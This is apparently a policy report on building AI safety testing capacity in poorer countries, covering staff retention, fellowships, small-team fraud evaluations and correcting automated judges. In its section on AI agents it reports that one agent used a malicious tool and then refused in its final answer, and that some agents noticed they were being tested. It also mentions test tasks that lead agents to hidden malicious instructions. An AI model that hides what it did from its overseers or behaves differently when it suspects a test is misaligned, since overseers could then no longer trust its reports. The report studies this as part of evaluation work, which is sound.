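Access to computing power, as well as pay, helps attract and keep technical staff. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. MATS gives each fellow a $12,000 computing budget. A lab that can't offer even a few hundred dollars of computing a month will find it hard to keep an ambitious engineer at any salary it could afford.

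### When donors weaken the host

Aid economists have studied how donors take staff from the institutions they want to strengthen. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, modelled a donor deciding how many government administrators to hire to manage its projects. Each hire helps the donor's projects but leaves the government with one fewer competent official, which harms all the projects that depend on the government. A donor with a large share of those projects bears most of the harm itself, so it hires fewer administrators.

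In a simplified version of the model, the donor hires the official if

*b* > *c* × [*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)]

where *b* is the gain to its own project, *c* is the total harm to the other projects, *s* is the donor's share of those other projects, and *a* is how much it cares about other donors' projects, from 0 to 1. Suppose the gain is 10 and the harm is 30. A selfish donor with 80 per cent of the projects would suffer 24 of the harm, so it leaves the official in place. A selfish donor with 10 per cent would suffer only 3, so it hires. If ten such donors each hire one official, each gains 10 and loses 30, and all ten end up worse off than if nobody had hired. A donor with a 10 per cent share and an *a* of 0.3 would count the harm as 11.1 and hold back.

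Knack and Rahman tested the idea across aid-receiving countries from 1982 to 2001, using a rating of bureaucratic quality that a commercial risk-assessment firm produces for investors. They measured fragmentation as 1 minus the sum of the donors' squared shares of aid. A country with four equal donors scores 0.75, while a country with one donor giving 85 per cent and three giving 5 per cent each scores 0.27. Bureaucratic quality fell more in countries with more fragmented aid. It also fell more where multilateral agencies, which they assumed to be less selfish, supplied a smaller share of the aid.

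Some later work also links having more donors to worse outcomes. Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2009) linked it to more corruption in the recipient government, and Kimura, Mori and Sawada (2012) linked it to slower growth. But an essay on the research blog GlobalDev describes the evidence that fragmentation harms recipients as "only partial and weak", and notes that some studies looked only at the poorest countries. Cross-country studies also can't show which officials left their posts. An investor's rating of a government may fall for many reasons, and donors may crowd into countries whose governments are already in trouble. The claim that donors poach officials is plausible and consistent with the data, but nobody has counted how many officials they hire away.

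Poaching probably has a stronger effect on AI programmes than in the statistics, because so few people can do the work. A ministry can manage after losing one administrator in fifty, but a lab that loses one of its two engineers stops testing. Under the model, companies and small foundations with one project in the country have the most reason to poach, while large public funders have more reason to hold back. AI4D already limits competition for staff usefully by requiring its projects to follow IDRC's day rates, which are consistent with FCDO's, so the two funders can't bid against each other. But according to FCDO, in its first year the programme removed an output on bringing funders together around a common approach, so its reviews no longer score coordination.

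A salary top-up is extra pay from a donor to someone who stays in a public job. It does less damage than poaching because the lab keeps the person. But it gives the engineer a reason to put the donor's project first and gives colleagues without a top-up a reason to resent it, and the engineer's pay falls when the grant ends. If three funders each pay for one day of the same engineer's week, the lab has only two days left for its own work. A funder can avoid most of these problems by paying through the host's payroll and attaching the money to the post, so that anyone who holds it gets the same pay whichever project they work on.

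### What training programmes have produced

The Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town has the most complete figures. From January to April 2026, it gave ten people three months of supervised research on how AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the organisers accepted about 1 in 100 applicants, and the ten came from eight countries: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. One fellow built a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can judge when to share private information, which is similar to the leakage tests in the institutes' joint exercise.

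The organisers put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow when they raised money on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. Stipends made up 46 per cent of this, accommodation 10 per cent and research managers 9 per cent. The research managers look like the best value, at about $1,850 a fellow. The mentors worked at places such as MIT and Google DeepMind. The managers guided the projects and coached the fellows, which spared the mentors much of the weekly supervision. A lab with one overworked professor could divide the work in the same way.

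It is less clear what the fellowship left in Cape Town. The foundation's closing announcement covers the fellows' research but not their next jobs. In a listing titled *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers promised at least 30 per cent of the places to South Africans and mentioned possible later posts at the university's AI safety hub. If only three of the ten fellows were South African, the programme cost about $68,000 for each South African it trained. That calculation is harsh, because the fellows also presented their work to researchers at Stellenbosch University, according to that university's Policy Innovation Lab. A cohort of about 20 began in November 2026 under PIBBSS, a research organisation that helped with the first one, so the city is becoming a regular venue. A funder that wants to build AI testing capacity in Africa should ask for the nationality and later employer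 of every fellow.

AI4D trains people inside universities. In its first year it supported 19 graduate students, 7 women and 12 men. One of them, Amina Salifu, a doctoral student at the lab in Ghana, has led training sessions for women developers. This is an early sign of a trainee becoming a trainer, but the number of students supported doesn't show how often this happens. The scholarships needed a second attempt. Few women with disabilities answered one call, and the organisers combined the selection process for women and for people with disabilities. AI4D (2026) reports a later round for women in seven countries, which supports doctoral candidates and early-career academics who supervise master's students.

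After a grantee reported problems with its three-tier mentoring scheme, AI4D also moved to a mix of two and three tiers to give mentors and mentees more direct contact. More direct contact means reaching fewer trainees. In a hypothetical three-tier scheme, a senior mentor with four hours a month advises four intermediate mentors, who each advise four trainees. The scheme reaches 16 trainees, but none of them meets the senior mentor. With two tiers, the senior mentor gives an hour each to four trainees. If the senior mentor instead advises two intermediates and two trainees, the scheme reaches ten trainees. For evaluation work, the direct places should go to people who are debugging their first test, because an intermediate who has never run one can't help much. This is consistent with FCDO's finding about the training on gender and disability, that researchers were most interested in mentoring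 with direct technical relevance to their work.

Kenya's ILINA Program shows how hard it is to judge training by where its alumni go. ILINA runs a seminar and a part-time research fellowship for young Africans interested in global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $294,000 grant for the fellowship to its organiser, Cecil Abungu. In 2024 the fellowship paid each fellow $3,500, and its alumni had gone on to programmes such as the GovAI research fellowship (ILINA Program, 2024). By 2026 the payment was $5,000, according to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. ILINA wants to raise it to $12,000 to match similar fellowships. Its appeal on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, cites a good record of placing people at leading AI governance organisations but gives no numbers. If most of those organisations are abroad, the fellows have benefited but Nairobi may have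 lost people it needs.

Volunteers run the cheapest programmes, but they run out of time. AI Safety East Africa trained 40 people in 2025 without outside funding, and 22 finished. Several promising projects then stalled because the group had nobody to supervise them, according to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. The group asked for at most $5,000 to finish the backlog, a quarter of the cost of one fellow in Cape Town.

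Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for six-month scholarships at the main university in Buenos Aires. Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* reports that six scholars took part in the first round and 15 have places in the next. At least five members of the wider community, including its directors, have full-time AI safety jobs. Two older Latin American programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and a fellowship at the ITAM university in Mexico City, have closed. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey, concludes that people in the region can enter the field but mostly go abroad, because no permanent institution exists there to keep them.

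Condor Camp also ran a course in South Africa in November 2024. Of its 24 participants, about eight applied for entry-level positions and two reached the later stages, according to its report on Manifund. Another two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. The numbers are small, but tracking what participants did next is more useful than counting certificates.

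Funded programmes in Asia are newer and tend to focus on policy. The Asia AI4D Observatory began a three-year programme in February 2026, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*. The London School of Economics ran courses on AI governance in the Philippines with FCDO, and LSE (2026) describes similar courses for Brazil, Argentina and Chile. Policy courses teach officials to read test reports, but other staff still have to learn to run the tests.

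### Training people or creating posts

A funder with $205,000 could pay for ten fellows for three months or, at the Philippine non-profit's rate, one employee for almost ten years. Neither option is obviously better. The fellows may all have left by the summer, while the longer-term post may stay empty because the salary is too low or because the advert requires five years' experience in work that few people were doing five years ago.

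Whether to fund training or a post first depends on whether the host is short of candidates or of jobs. Buenos Aires and East Africa seem to be short of jobs, since trained people are already there and the work stops for lack of a salary. A regulator that has advertised for an engineer twice without a suitable applicant is short of candidates, and should take in trainees first. Many hosts could do both. With $205,000, a funder could pay for six fellows and then keep one of them in a local post for nearly four years. The post should exist before the fellowship starts, with a salary and a line manager, because a fellow who has to wait months for a job offer will have taken another job.

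### Starting from the talent that exists

FAIR Forward argues that funders should plan on the basis that lower-income countries already have excellent AI experts and universities. It says that portraying expertise there as scarce sends the money back to institutions in rich countries, while emphasising its abundance strengthens local partners in negotiations. In one case from its training courses, a local partner used an AI curriculum it had written as leverage with an international partner. FAIR Forward recommends local trainers, partly because they become professional contacts for their students, and suggests making a local partner mandatory even in mixed teams.

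Application figures support this for beginners. AI Safety East Africa had more than 150 applicants for 40 places. *Running the Bogotá hub* reports that 179 people applied to join one site of an AI safety hackathon for poorer countries, which cost $104 per participant, and that the organiser ran out of time before running out of money or talented people. FAIR Forward found that the format of its courses had put off many women. More women applied when it offered childcare, recorded sessions and flexible hours, and courses that invited mothers to apply drew a very large response.

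Experienced people are scarcer than trainees. Only two of the 13 participants who answered a survey in Bogotá had published work on AI safety. The survey of Latin America dates the oldest efforts there to 2022 and lists a shortage of senior researchers among the main gaps. So a funder can expect to fill trainee places locally and should hire local organisations to run the training, but may have to bring in senior supervisors from elsewhere for a few years.

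Emigrants are an obvious source of help. An engineer who leaves a host institution for London still knows the lab and speaks Twi, and could review a test or introduce staff to an employer. The Carnegie African Diaspora Fellowship Program organises this kind of help for universities. It pairs African-born academics in the United States and Canada with colleagues at African universities to work on courses, research and the supervision of graduate students (IIE, *CADFP Legacy Report*, 2024).

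Informal contact with engineers who have emigrated seems to do little for a lab on its own. The economists John Gibson and David McKenzie (2012) surveyed highly skilled emigrants from Ghana, Tonga, Papua New Guinea and two other countries. The emigrants passed on plenty of information about jobs and study abroad, but shared little knowledge with governments or businesses at home. An informal network may therefore help the next engineer emigrate. A paid agreement for, say, four hours of code review a month is more likely to help the lab, and is best signed before the engineer leaves, while both sides still know what needs doing.

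### Ways of keeping people

A career post is a job with a salary scale, a route to promotion and time for the person's own research. The best evidence for such posts comes from older programmes that trained people who already had employers. CIRCLE (2018), a British-funded scheme that placed African climate researchers at other African institutions for a year, followed up its fellows and found that 19 had been promoted, 12 of whom credited the scheme, and 61 were mentoring colleagues. Their main complaints were a lack of time, money and recognition from their institutions. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *Academic Fellowship Summary* (2022) questioned fellows who had spent time in Britain, along with their hosts and home employers, and concluded that the employers had also benefited, despite shortages of resources. Both schemes were reviewing themselves, and people who already have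 academic jobs are less likely to leave than new graduates. The reviews still suggest that a host should write protected hours for testing into the employment contract, because otherwise a newly trained lecturer will return to a full teaching load.

In a joint appointment, a person works for two employers, and the higher pay from one lets them afford to work for the other. Claude Formanek, a research manager on the Cape Town fellowship, was also a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town and a research engineer at the AI company InstaDeep. This is only one case, but it shows how a local programme can get a company engineer whose full salary it probably couldn't match. The employers should agree which days the person works for each of them. An engineer who tests AI models also shouldn't score the other employer's products.

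Bonding means that the trainee agrees to work for the host for a fixed period or repay the cost of the training. Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009) reviewed schemes that pay health workers in return for service in areas short of staff. Participants were more likely than others to work in such areas in the long run, but less likely to stay at their first placement, and the schemes may have attracted people who would have gone anyway. For AI, a bond might therefore keep someone in the country more reliably than in one lab. It would also do little to deter a rich employer, which could repay a $20,500 fellowship with a few months of the salary it is offering. A one-year bond after a year's training seems reasonable, but a five-year bond would mostly put off the best applicants.

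Pooled salaries are one way to stop donors bidding against each other for staff. Funders pay into one fund, and the host uses it to raise pay for a whole category of staff on a published scale. Malawi did this from 2005, when donors helped the government pay a 52 per cent top-up to eleven categories of health worker. O'Neil and colleagues (2010) found that the number of professional health workers rose 53 per cent, from 5,453 in 2004 to 8,369 in 2009. Malawi also expanded its training schools in those years, so the top-up accounts for only part of the increase, and the government had a larger wage bill to cover once donors withdrew.

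AI testing would need a far smaller pool of engineers. Ten engineers across several labs, at $1,750 a month each, would cost $210,000 a year, about as much as the Cape Town fellowship cost for three months. Funders that already share day rates could add a rule that nobody hires from a pooled lab without giving six months' notice and paying to train a replacement. By Knack and Rahman's reasoning, each funder would then bear more of the harm that its hiring now causes the others.

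## Running a sound evaluation with a small team

A team of 3.7 posts can run the illustrative Kenyan test of mobile-money fraud by itself. The 40 tasks produce 720 answers, 240 from each of three models. This takes very little computing, and people can read every answer in a few weeks. Small teams mostly go wrong before and after the computing, by choosing tasks that miss local harms, bringing in ethics reviewers too late, or trusting an automated judge that nobody has checked.

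### Choosing a harm and writing the tasks

The host should start with a harm that people in the country already suffer and that some local body could act on. M-Pesa fraud is one example, since customers lose money to it and a regulator could restrict the messages that banks let AI agents send.

Translating an English test is quicker but can miss the local harm altogether. Seah and colleagues describe a fraud task in which an AI agent invents an identity and applies for a US Social Security number. A Swahili translation would still show whether the agent refuses, but few Kenyan fraudsters would ask for this. Kenya's own tasks include one that a test writer in the United States would probably not have thought of. It tells the agent to pose as a salesperson and talk a customer through a payment by USSD, the short codes people dial on basic phones to move money. Both agents did so, in English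 and in Telugu.

The joint exercise on ten languages had the same problem with privacy. Vij and colleagues print a Telugu prompt, taken from a Japanese dataset, that asks whether a man in Yokohama is the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model replied with near-gibberish about a film star, so the scorers learned that it writes poor Telugu but learned very little about whether it protects the privacy of people in Hyderabad. Of the three multilingual safety tests that Adan and colleagues examined, only the one with Kenya's fraud tasks included risks defined from African contexts.

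Results from tasks written from scratch are harder to compare with other countries' results, so adapting a shared task is a useful compromise. Singapore's team, for example, replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with the Indian company Airtel and its payment service in the Hindi version of Kenya's tasks. A reasonable split of the 40 tasks might be 20 new ones about local frauds, 10 adapted from a public test and 10 harmless requests, such as a genuine reminder never to share a PIN. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

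One person can edit a machine translation and a second can review it, as Canada's team did for Telugu. Draft quality varies by language. The Cantonese drafts were mixed with Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Some hosts can use local models for the first draft. Sunbird AI, for example, has built models that handle nearly all of Uganda's languages, and *Sunflower* (2025) reports the best translation accuracy so far for 24 of the 31.

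Tests of AI agents need more care because the simulated tools also contain text. In the Telugu tasks, the team wrote people's names in Telugu script. Some agents turned the names back into Latin letters, so the tool found no match and the task failed. On the tasks about sensitive information, the two agents had technical failures in about 14 and 18 per cent of cases in Telugu, against 1.3 and 11.6 per cent in English. A team that counted these failures as unsafe behaviour would have mistaken spelling problems for safety problems. Trying five tasks in each language before translating the rest would catch most such faults.

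### Ethics review before the system is built

A late ethics review can't change much. By the time Eticas audited the Latin American child-welfare model, its developers had already decided that it would predict whether a child would be separated from the family. An auditor at that stage can count the missed children and the false alarms, and the owner can move the threshold for an alert. A reviewer at the design stage could have asked whether separation was the right thing to predict, since it depends on caseworkers' decisions as well as on the danger to the child. The developers could then have changed the target without having to build a new model.

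Late reviews still have some value, as Eticas's thirteen assessments for FAIR Forward showed. But they mostly lead to repairs, such as a new threshold, a clearer warning or more data on a neglected group. They can't fix a failure to get consent, because a team that has already recorded 500 people's voices can no longer ask their permission first.

The test itself also needs an early review for possible harm. The tools in Kenya's Safaricom task were simulated, so no customer received the false link, but the link's address now appears in a public report, and a fraudster could register it if nobody owns it. An early reviewer might have suggested an address that nobody can register. A reviewer should also ask whether the scorers know they will be reading violent or abusive text, and whether they can stop.

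A small host may need only an hour at the planning stage with someone from outside the team to go through who could be hurt by the data, the test or a wrong result. A second, shorter session before publication can deal with anything that has come up since.

### Running the models

The evaluation engineer needs a program that sends every task to every model and stores the complete answers. It should also record each model's exact version, the date and the settings, because companies update models without renaming them. Singapore's Moonshot platform can do much of this.

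Models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise on agents, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a small team gains little from making more than five attempts.

Adding new tasks improves an estimate more than repeating the same ones. Suppose an agent writes the fraudulent message in 6 of the 40 tasks, or 15 per cent. The 95 per cent range for its rate on similar tasks is about 7 to 29 per cent, and running the same 40 tasks again will hardly narrow it. Kenya's original ten tasks can show that a harm happens but not how often, because an agent that failed five of them could have a true failure rate anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent.

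### Scoring by hand

The two language experts should write down what counts as a failure, with examples, before they read any answers. Answers that give a warning and then help anyway caused a lot of the trouble in the joint exercises. When asked how to find a person's address from their IP address, one model warned that this could be illegal and then outlined how to do it. A scoring rule for fraud should count harmful help as a failure even if it comes with a warning.

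The experts then score without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated judge's, and a third person settles the differences. Comparing the experts' verdicts shows how often people disagree, which the team needs to know before it can assess the automated judge. In the SAfriSenti project, three native speakers labelled each tweet as positive, neutral or negative. *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models* (Mabokela, Primus and Celik, 2025) reports that all three agreed on 66.5 per cent of the tweets and exactly two agreed on 33.27 per cent. Pairs of labellers therefore agreed about 78 per cent of the time on average (0.665 + 0.3327/3).

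An automated judge that disagreed with a person on 22 per cent of those tweets would have done as well as a second person. The figure may be higher or lower when people judge fraud, rather than sentiment, using a clear scoring rule. In the multilingual exercise, most languages had few scorers, and some Korean scorers changed their minds when they reread an answer. Some of the disagreement attributed to the automated judges in the exercises may therefore come from human inconsistency.

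At five minutes an answer, each scorer needs 60 hours to score 720 answers, or three weeks working half time. Paying both scorers at the Philippine non-profit's rate would cost about $1,300 in total.

### What the joint exercises found about automated judges

An automated judge can score the same answers in minutes, so a team short of time will want to use one. In the multilingual exercise, the judge and the human scorers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The rate for Swahili was below 5 per cent, which is surprising because Kenya's team described several kinds of mistake. The scorers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have lowered the disagreement rates.

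The agents were harder to judge. One judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Telugu, Hindi and Swahili had the highest rates in most categories. (Australia's chapter on Mandarin reports 45 per cent on fraud and 65 per cent on leaks of information for one judge, which is outside that range. It probably counted tasks that people had marked "not applicable", which the main figures exclude.)

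A judge can miss most unacceptable answers and still have a low rate of disagreement with people. Japan's team compared the judge with people on 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. People found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, and the judge caught 41 of them. They found 30 from the second, and the judge caught 11. For the second model, the judge and the people disagreed about safety on only 19 of 400 answers, or 4.75 per cent, even though the judge had missed nearly two-thirds of the failures. A judge that passed every answer would have disagreed on only 7.5 per cent.

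The team should therefore record a judge's catch rate, the share of true failures that it flags, and its false-flag rate, the share of good answers that it flags. Japan's judge had a false-flag rate of zero for both models, so everything it flagged was a real failure, but it caught only 51 and 37 per cent of true failures.

### Correcting a judge's score

With these two numbers, the team can work back from the judge's raw score to the true failure rate. The judge flags the failures it catches plus the good answers it gets wrong:

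share flagged = true failure rate × catch rate + (1 − true failure rate) × false-flag rate

Rearranging gives

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose an AI judge flags 20 per cent of answers as failures, catches 80 per cent of true failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good answers. The true failure rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14 per cent. Rogan and Gladen worked out this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

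Uncorrected scores also make models look more alike than they are. With the same judge, a model that fails 14 per cent of the time appears to fail 20 per cent, and one that fails 60 per cent appears to fail 52 per cent, so a real gap of 46 points is measured as 32.

#### How many answers people must check

The catch rate and the false-flag rate come from a random sample of answers that people have also scored. A team may begin by estimating how often the judge and the people disagree. If the rate is around 30 per cent and the team wants to know it to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs

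1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 323 answers

A random sample of 224 answers is enough if the whole test has only 720, because the sample is then a large part of the total.

The catch rate is harder to estimate precisely because failures are rare. If 14 per cent of answers are failures, a sample of 323 contains only about 46 of them, so the estimated catch rate could be wrong by 12 points either way. With all the uncertainties included, the formula used by Lee and colleagues gives a corrected failure rate of 14 per cent, plus or minus 6.5 points.

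The team could also ignore the judge and use only the human verdicts on the same 323 answers. That gives 14 per cent, give or take 3.8 points, which is a better estimate because correcting for the judge's mistakes adds more uncertainty than its extra 397 scores remove. Lee and colleagues describe the conditions under which a corrected judge does better than human scoring alone, and a small test with a mediocre judge does not meet them.

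*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, prediction-powered inference, which takes the failure rate the judge finds across all the answers and subtracts the amount by which it overcounted failures on the hand-checked ones. A refined version, which gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate, would reduce the margin in this example from 3.8 points to about 3.3. That is hardly worth the trouble of setting it up.

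The judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. In the example it would flag 144 of the 720 answers, including 82 of the roughly 103 true failures. Someone looking for vivid cases to show a regulator could read those 144 first. But a host with fewer than about a thousand answers should score them all by hand and use the judge's scores as a check. The host can leave more of the scoring to the judge in later rounds, when the test is much larger and the team knows the judge's weaknesses.

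#### Why one check per judge is not enough

Checking the judge on one model's answers and applying the same correction to every model saves time, but it can reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, which is 0.70 in the example above. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A shared correction there made the better model look worse, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out a mistake.

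The fraud test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose model A truly fails 20 per cent of tasks and model B 30 per cent. The judge catches 80 per cent of A's failures but only 45 per cent of B's, because B mixes languages and stops halfway through tasks. The judge also wrongly flags 10 per cent of good answers from both. It then flags 24 per cent of A's answers and 20.5 per cent of B's. If the team corrects both figures with the rates it measured on A, it reports 20 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B, and recommends B, the more dangerous model.

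Kenya's results show this risk in Swahili. On fraud tasks, the two judges disagreed with people about 19.5 and 22.1 per cent of the safer agent's results, but about 40.3 and 53.2 per cent of the less safe agent's, which often asked for more details instead of refusing or finishing. A correction based on another language would be no safer, because judges can err in opposite directions. Japan's judge failed to label more than half of the refusals that people identified for one model, while Kenya's judge labelled significantly more results as refusals than people did.

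Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model's answers and publishing the figures. For a host with three models and 240 answers from each, this is another reason to score all 720 answers by hand.

### Reporting the result

Journalists and ministers will ask for an overall pass rate, but it can hide the judge's errors as well as the model's. In the Japanese part of the exercise on agents, one judge was too lenient on openly harmful requests, with a pass rate about 14 points higher than people's. It was too strict on harmless requests that led the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, with a pass rate about 29 points lower. Weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, the two errors almost cancel out, leaving the judge's overall pass rate only about 3 points above people's. France's team concluded that evaluators should report each kind of task separately,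 and small teams should do the same.

A report to the Kenyan regulator could begin, "Model A wrote a convincing Safaricom message asking for a PIN in 6 of 40 tasks." It should then give the range of 7 to 29 per cent, the results in each language, and two or three full answers with translations. Technical failures need a separate line, so that a broken tool doesn't look like a refusal. If an automated judge scored any answers, the report should give the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate for each model, and the number of answers that people checked.

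The team should also avoid ranking models whose scores are close. In the exercise on agents, each model had 156 tasks in each language, so a gap of two percentage points equalled about three tasks.

### What two small budgets achieved

Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti show how much a small team can do by building on other people's data and models. They trained and tested models in African languages, which takes many of the same skills as safety testing, though neither tested safety.

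In Sunbird's study *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, on Kinyarwanda recordings from a public competition. They trained one version on each of eight amounts of data, from one hour to the full set of about 1,400 hours, and tested every version on the same 1,000 recordings. The model got 12.5 per cent of words wrong after training on 50 hours, 9.8 per cent after 200 hours and 7.1 per cent after the full set. After one hour, it did slightly worse than Whisper without this training.

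Adan and colleagues estimate that this study took about 20 GPU-hours, but that is roughly the length of the longest single run (20.9 hours). The eight training runs took about 86 GPU-hours in total, and testing took another 27. Even at Google's top price of $64,000 a month, or about $88 an hour, those 113 hours would cost less than $10,000. The work was cheap mainly because others had already recorded and transcribed the speech.

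In Sunbird's error analysis, Akera and colleagues looked at 2,187 Kikuyu recordings on which their model had done very badly. In 38.6 per cent of them, the reference transcript, which served as the answer key, was noisy or unclear. A team that skipped this check would have blamed the model for faults in the test. The 50-hour threshold may not carry over to other models. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared three models in six languages and suggests 150 to 200 hours as a first target for some of them. One model got worse at Swahili with more data.

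SAfriSenti's team ran the largest models on a desktop computer with an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card and paid for Google and Amazon cloud services to run the rest. It recruited three unpaid native speakers for each language, trained them at a workshop and gave them tweets to label in batches of 1,000. Experts reviewed each batch and discussed the errors with the labellers before the next one. The labelling software was free for academic use. The work lasted from March to June 2022.

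To save the volunteers' time, the team first labelled the isiZulu and isiXhosa tweets automatically, using emojis and lists of emotional words. People labelled about 12,200 of the roughly 70,500 tweets in these two languages. Relying on automatic labels weakened the test. The isiZulu test set has 9,007 tweets, but people labelled only 7,112 isiZulu tweets, so at least 1,895 test labels seem to have come from the automatic rules. The team also left the emojis in the tweets, so a model could score well on part of the test by learning which emojis the rules counted as happy. A safety team that uses one AI model to label the test set for another takes the same risk. It can avoid this by having people label the whole test set, even if machines label the training data.

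A team can also ask less of volunteers than of paid staff. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, employed 30 annotators, 10 language coordinators, 3 senior annotators and 2 administrators. Each language had three native speakers and a coordinator, who reviewed the speakers' trial tasks before the real work began. Everyone had a contract that explained the purpose of the data. At four people per language, a host that tests in two languages would need eight people for a few weeks, and the grant should pay them.

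### AI agents as evaluation staff

An AI agent can now write the program that sends the prompts, build the simulated tools, run the test and draft the charts. A host could have an agent do most of the tool-writing that Singapore's team did by hand in 2025, and have an engineer check the agent's work.

| Step | What an agent can take over | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harm | Collecting news reports and published complaints | Decide which harm matters and who could be hurt |
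| Writing the tasks | Draft translations, variations and simulated tools | Supply the local frauds and correct the language |
| Running the models | Writing the code and finding missing answers | Hold the accounts and read a sample of the logs |
| Scoring | Sorting answers so that people read likely failures first | Give the verdicts and settle disagreements |
| Analysis | Calculating ranges and drawing charts | Choose the sample and sign the report |

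The joint exercises give some idea of how far to trust an agent, although today's agents are much more capable than the models tested in 2025. South Korea's team found cases where an agent used a malicious tool and then refused the task in its final answer. An engineer should therefore check the logs to see what an agent did rather than rely on its summary. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, partly because the tools were unrealistic. An agent can make the tools more realistic, but a Kenyan who uses M-Pesa every day will see at once if a menu is wrong.

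Agents save more engineering time than any other kind of staff time, but the host should still keep two engineers. The statistician can leave the arithmetic to the agent and spend the weekly day choosing samples and questioning results. Demand for native speakers will probably rise, because an agent can make it easy to produce many more answers. At five minutes per answer, hand scoring 4,000 answers takes each scorer 333 hours, compared with 60 hours for 720 answers. Unless the budget for language experts grows too, the team will be tempted to use an unchecked automated judge.

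Agents also make the host dependent on the companies that sell them. A company can raise its prices. It can also replace the model between two rounds of testing, and a change in the scores may then come from the new judge rather than the model under test. Using a company's agent to test that company's models creates a conflict of interest, and the company may also see the tasks before the results come out. An agent with strong safeguards may refuse to write phishing messages even for a test.

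A small host can limit this dependence fairly cheaply. It can use an agent from a different company than the model it is testing. The multilingual exercise took a similar step to avoid bias, using a judge from a different model family. The host can also keep a downloaded copy of an open-weight model as a second judge, since nobody else can change or withdraw that copy. Before each new round, the team can rerun the judge on a few hundred answers that people have already scored, to check whether its catch rate has changed.

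## Keeping the work going when the grant ends

A test result describes one version of one model, and companies replace their models every few months. Masakhane's Uhura test, for example, reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A team that retests whenever an important model changes therefore needs regular funding, but most grants stop after one to five years. Many aid projects leave behind something that stays useful for a while after the grant ends, such as trained nurses or photographs of crop diseases.

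The tasks stay useful much longer than the results. A false message asking for an M-Pesa PIN will probably still be a fraud in three years. A host that keeps its tasks, scoring rules and hand-scored answers can therefore run another round fairly cheaply. At the Philippine non-profit's pay rate, the 720-answer fraud test would take about $1,300 of hand scoring and $1,750 for a month of an engineer's time. Model fees of $1,000 would bring the total to about $4,000. Two rounds a year would cost about $8,000 (roughly £6,000), provided the engineer still works there and can spare two months.

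### What stops, and when

The parts of a project stop at different times, and some stop before the grant does.

| What stops | When | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | On the last day of the grant, though staff start looking for other jobs months earlier | A written decision on each post a year ahead |
| Company credits | Usually 12 months after the award | Cash in the budget for at least one round a year |
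| Cloud accounts | When nobody pays the bill, or when the contractor who owns the account leaves | An account in the host's name |
| Data hosting | Soon after the last payment, when the provider may delete the files | A copy on the host's own disk and another in a university archive |
| Maintenance contracts | On the end date | A named successor, with the code and passwords |
| Permission to use data | Often on the project's end date | An agreement that covers later test rounds |

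Company credits are the least dependable item. In December 2025, Adan and colleagues read the terms of the access programmes their African projects had used and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal, so researchers have to apply again each time. The main programmes are still short and small.

| Provider | Usual award | Time limit | Another award | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
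| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 | 12 months | No extension or renewal of credits | Reviews every three months, then 4 to 6 weeks for the credits |
| Anthropic | $1,000, rarely more | Not stated | New application | Reviews once a month |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Up to $5,000 for students, no cap for staff | 12 months | Finite projects only | 90 to 120 days |
| Google Cloud | Up to $5,000 for faculty and postdocs, $1,000 for doctoral students | 365 days | Once only for faculty and postdocs, yearly for doctoral students | 6 to 8 weeks |

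Two of these terms are stricter than Adan and colleagues recorded. They found no stated duration for OpenAI's credits, but OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* now sets a one-year limit. They list Google's credits as open to competitive reapplication, but under Google's *Application guidelines* a professor can apply only once, although one who refers two qualified colleagues may get another award. Google can also revoke credits. AWS excludes ongoing research and general lab funding, which rules out most repeated testing.

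A $1,000 award is enough for a small test. If 240 of the 720 fraud runs use an OpenAI model, it covers them at up to about $4 each. But the credits arrive too slowly to keep up with new models. If OpenAI releases a model on 1 July, a host that applies that day waits for the September review and then up to six weeks for the credits. It may start testing in November, and by then OpenAI may have released the next version.

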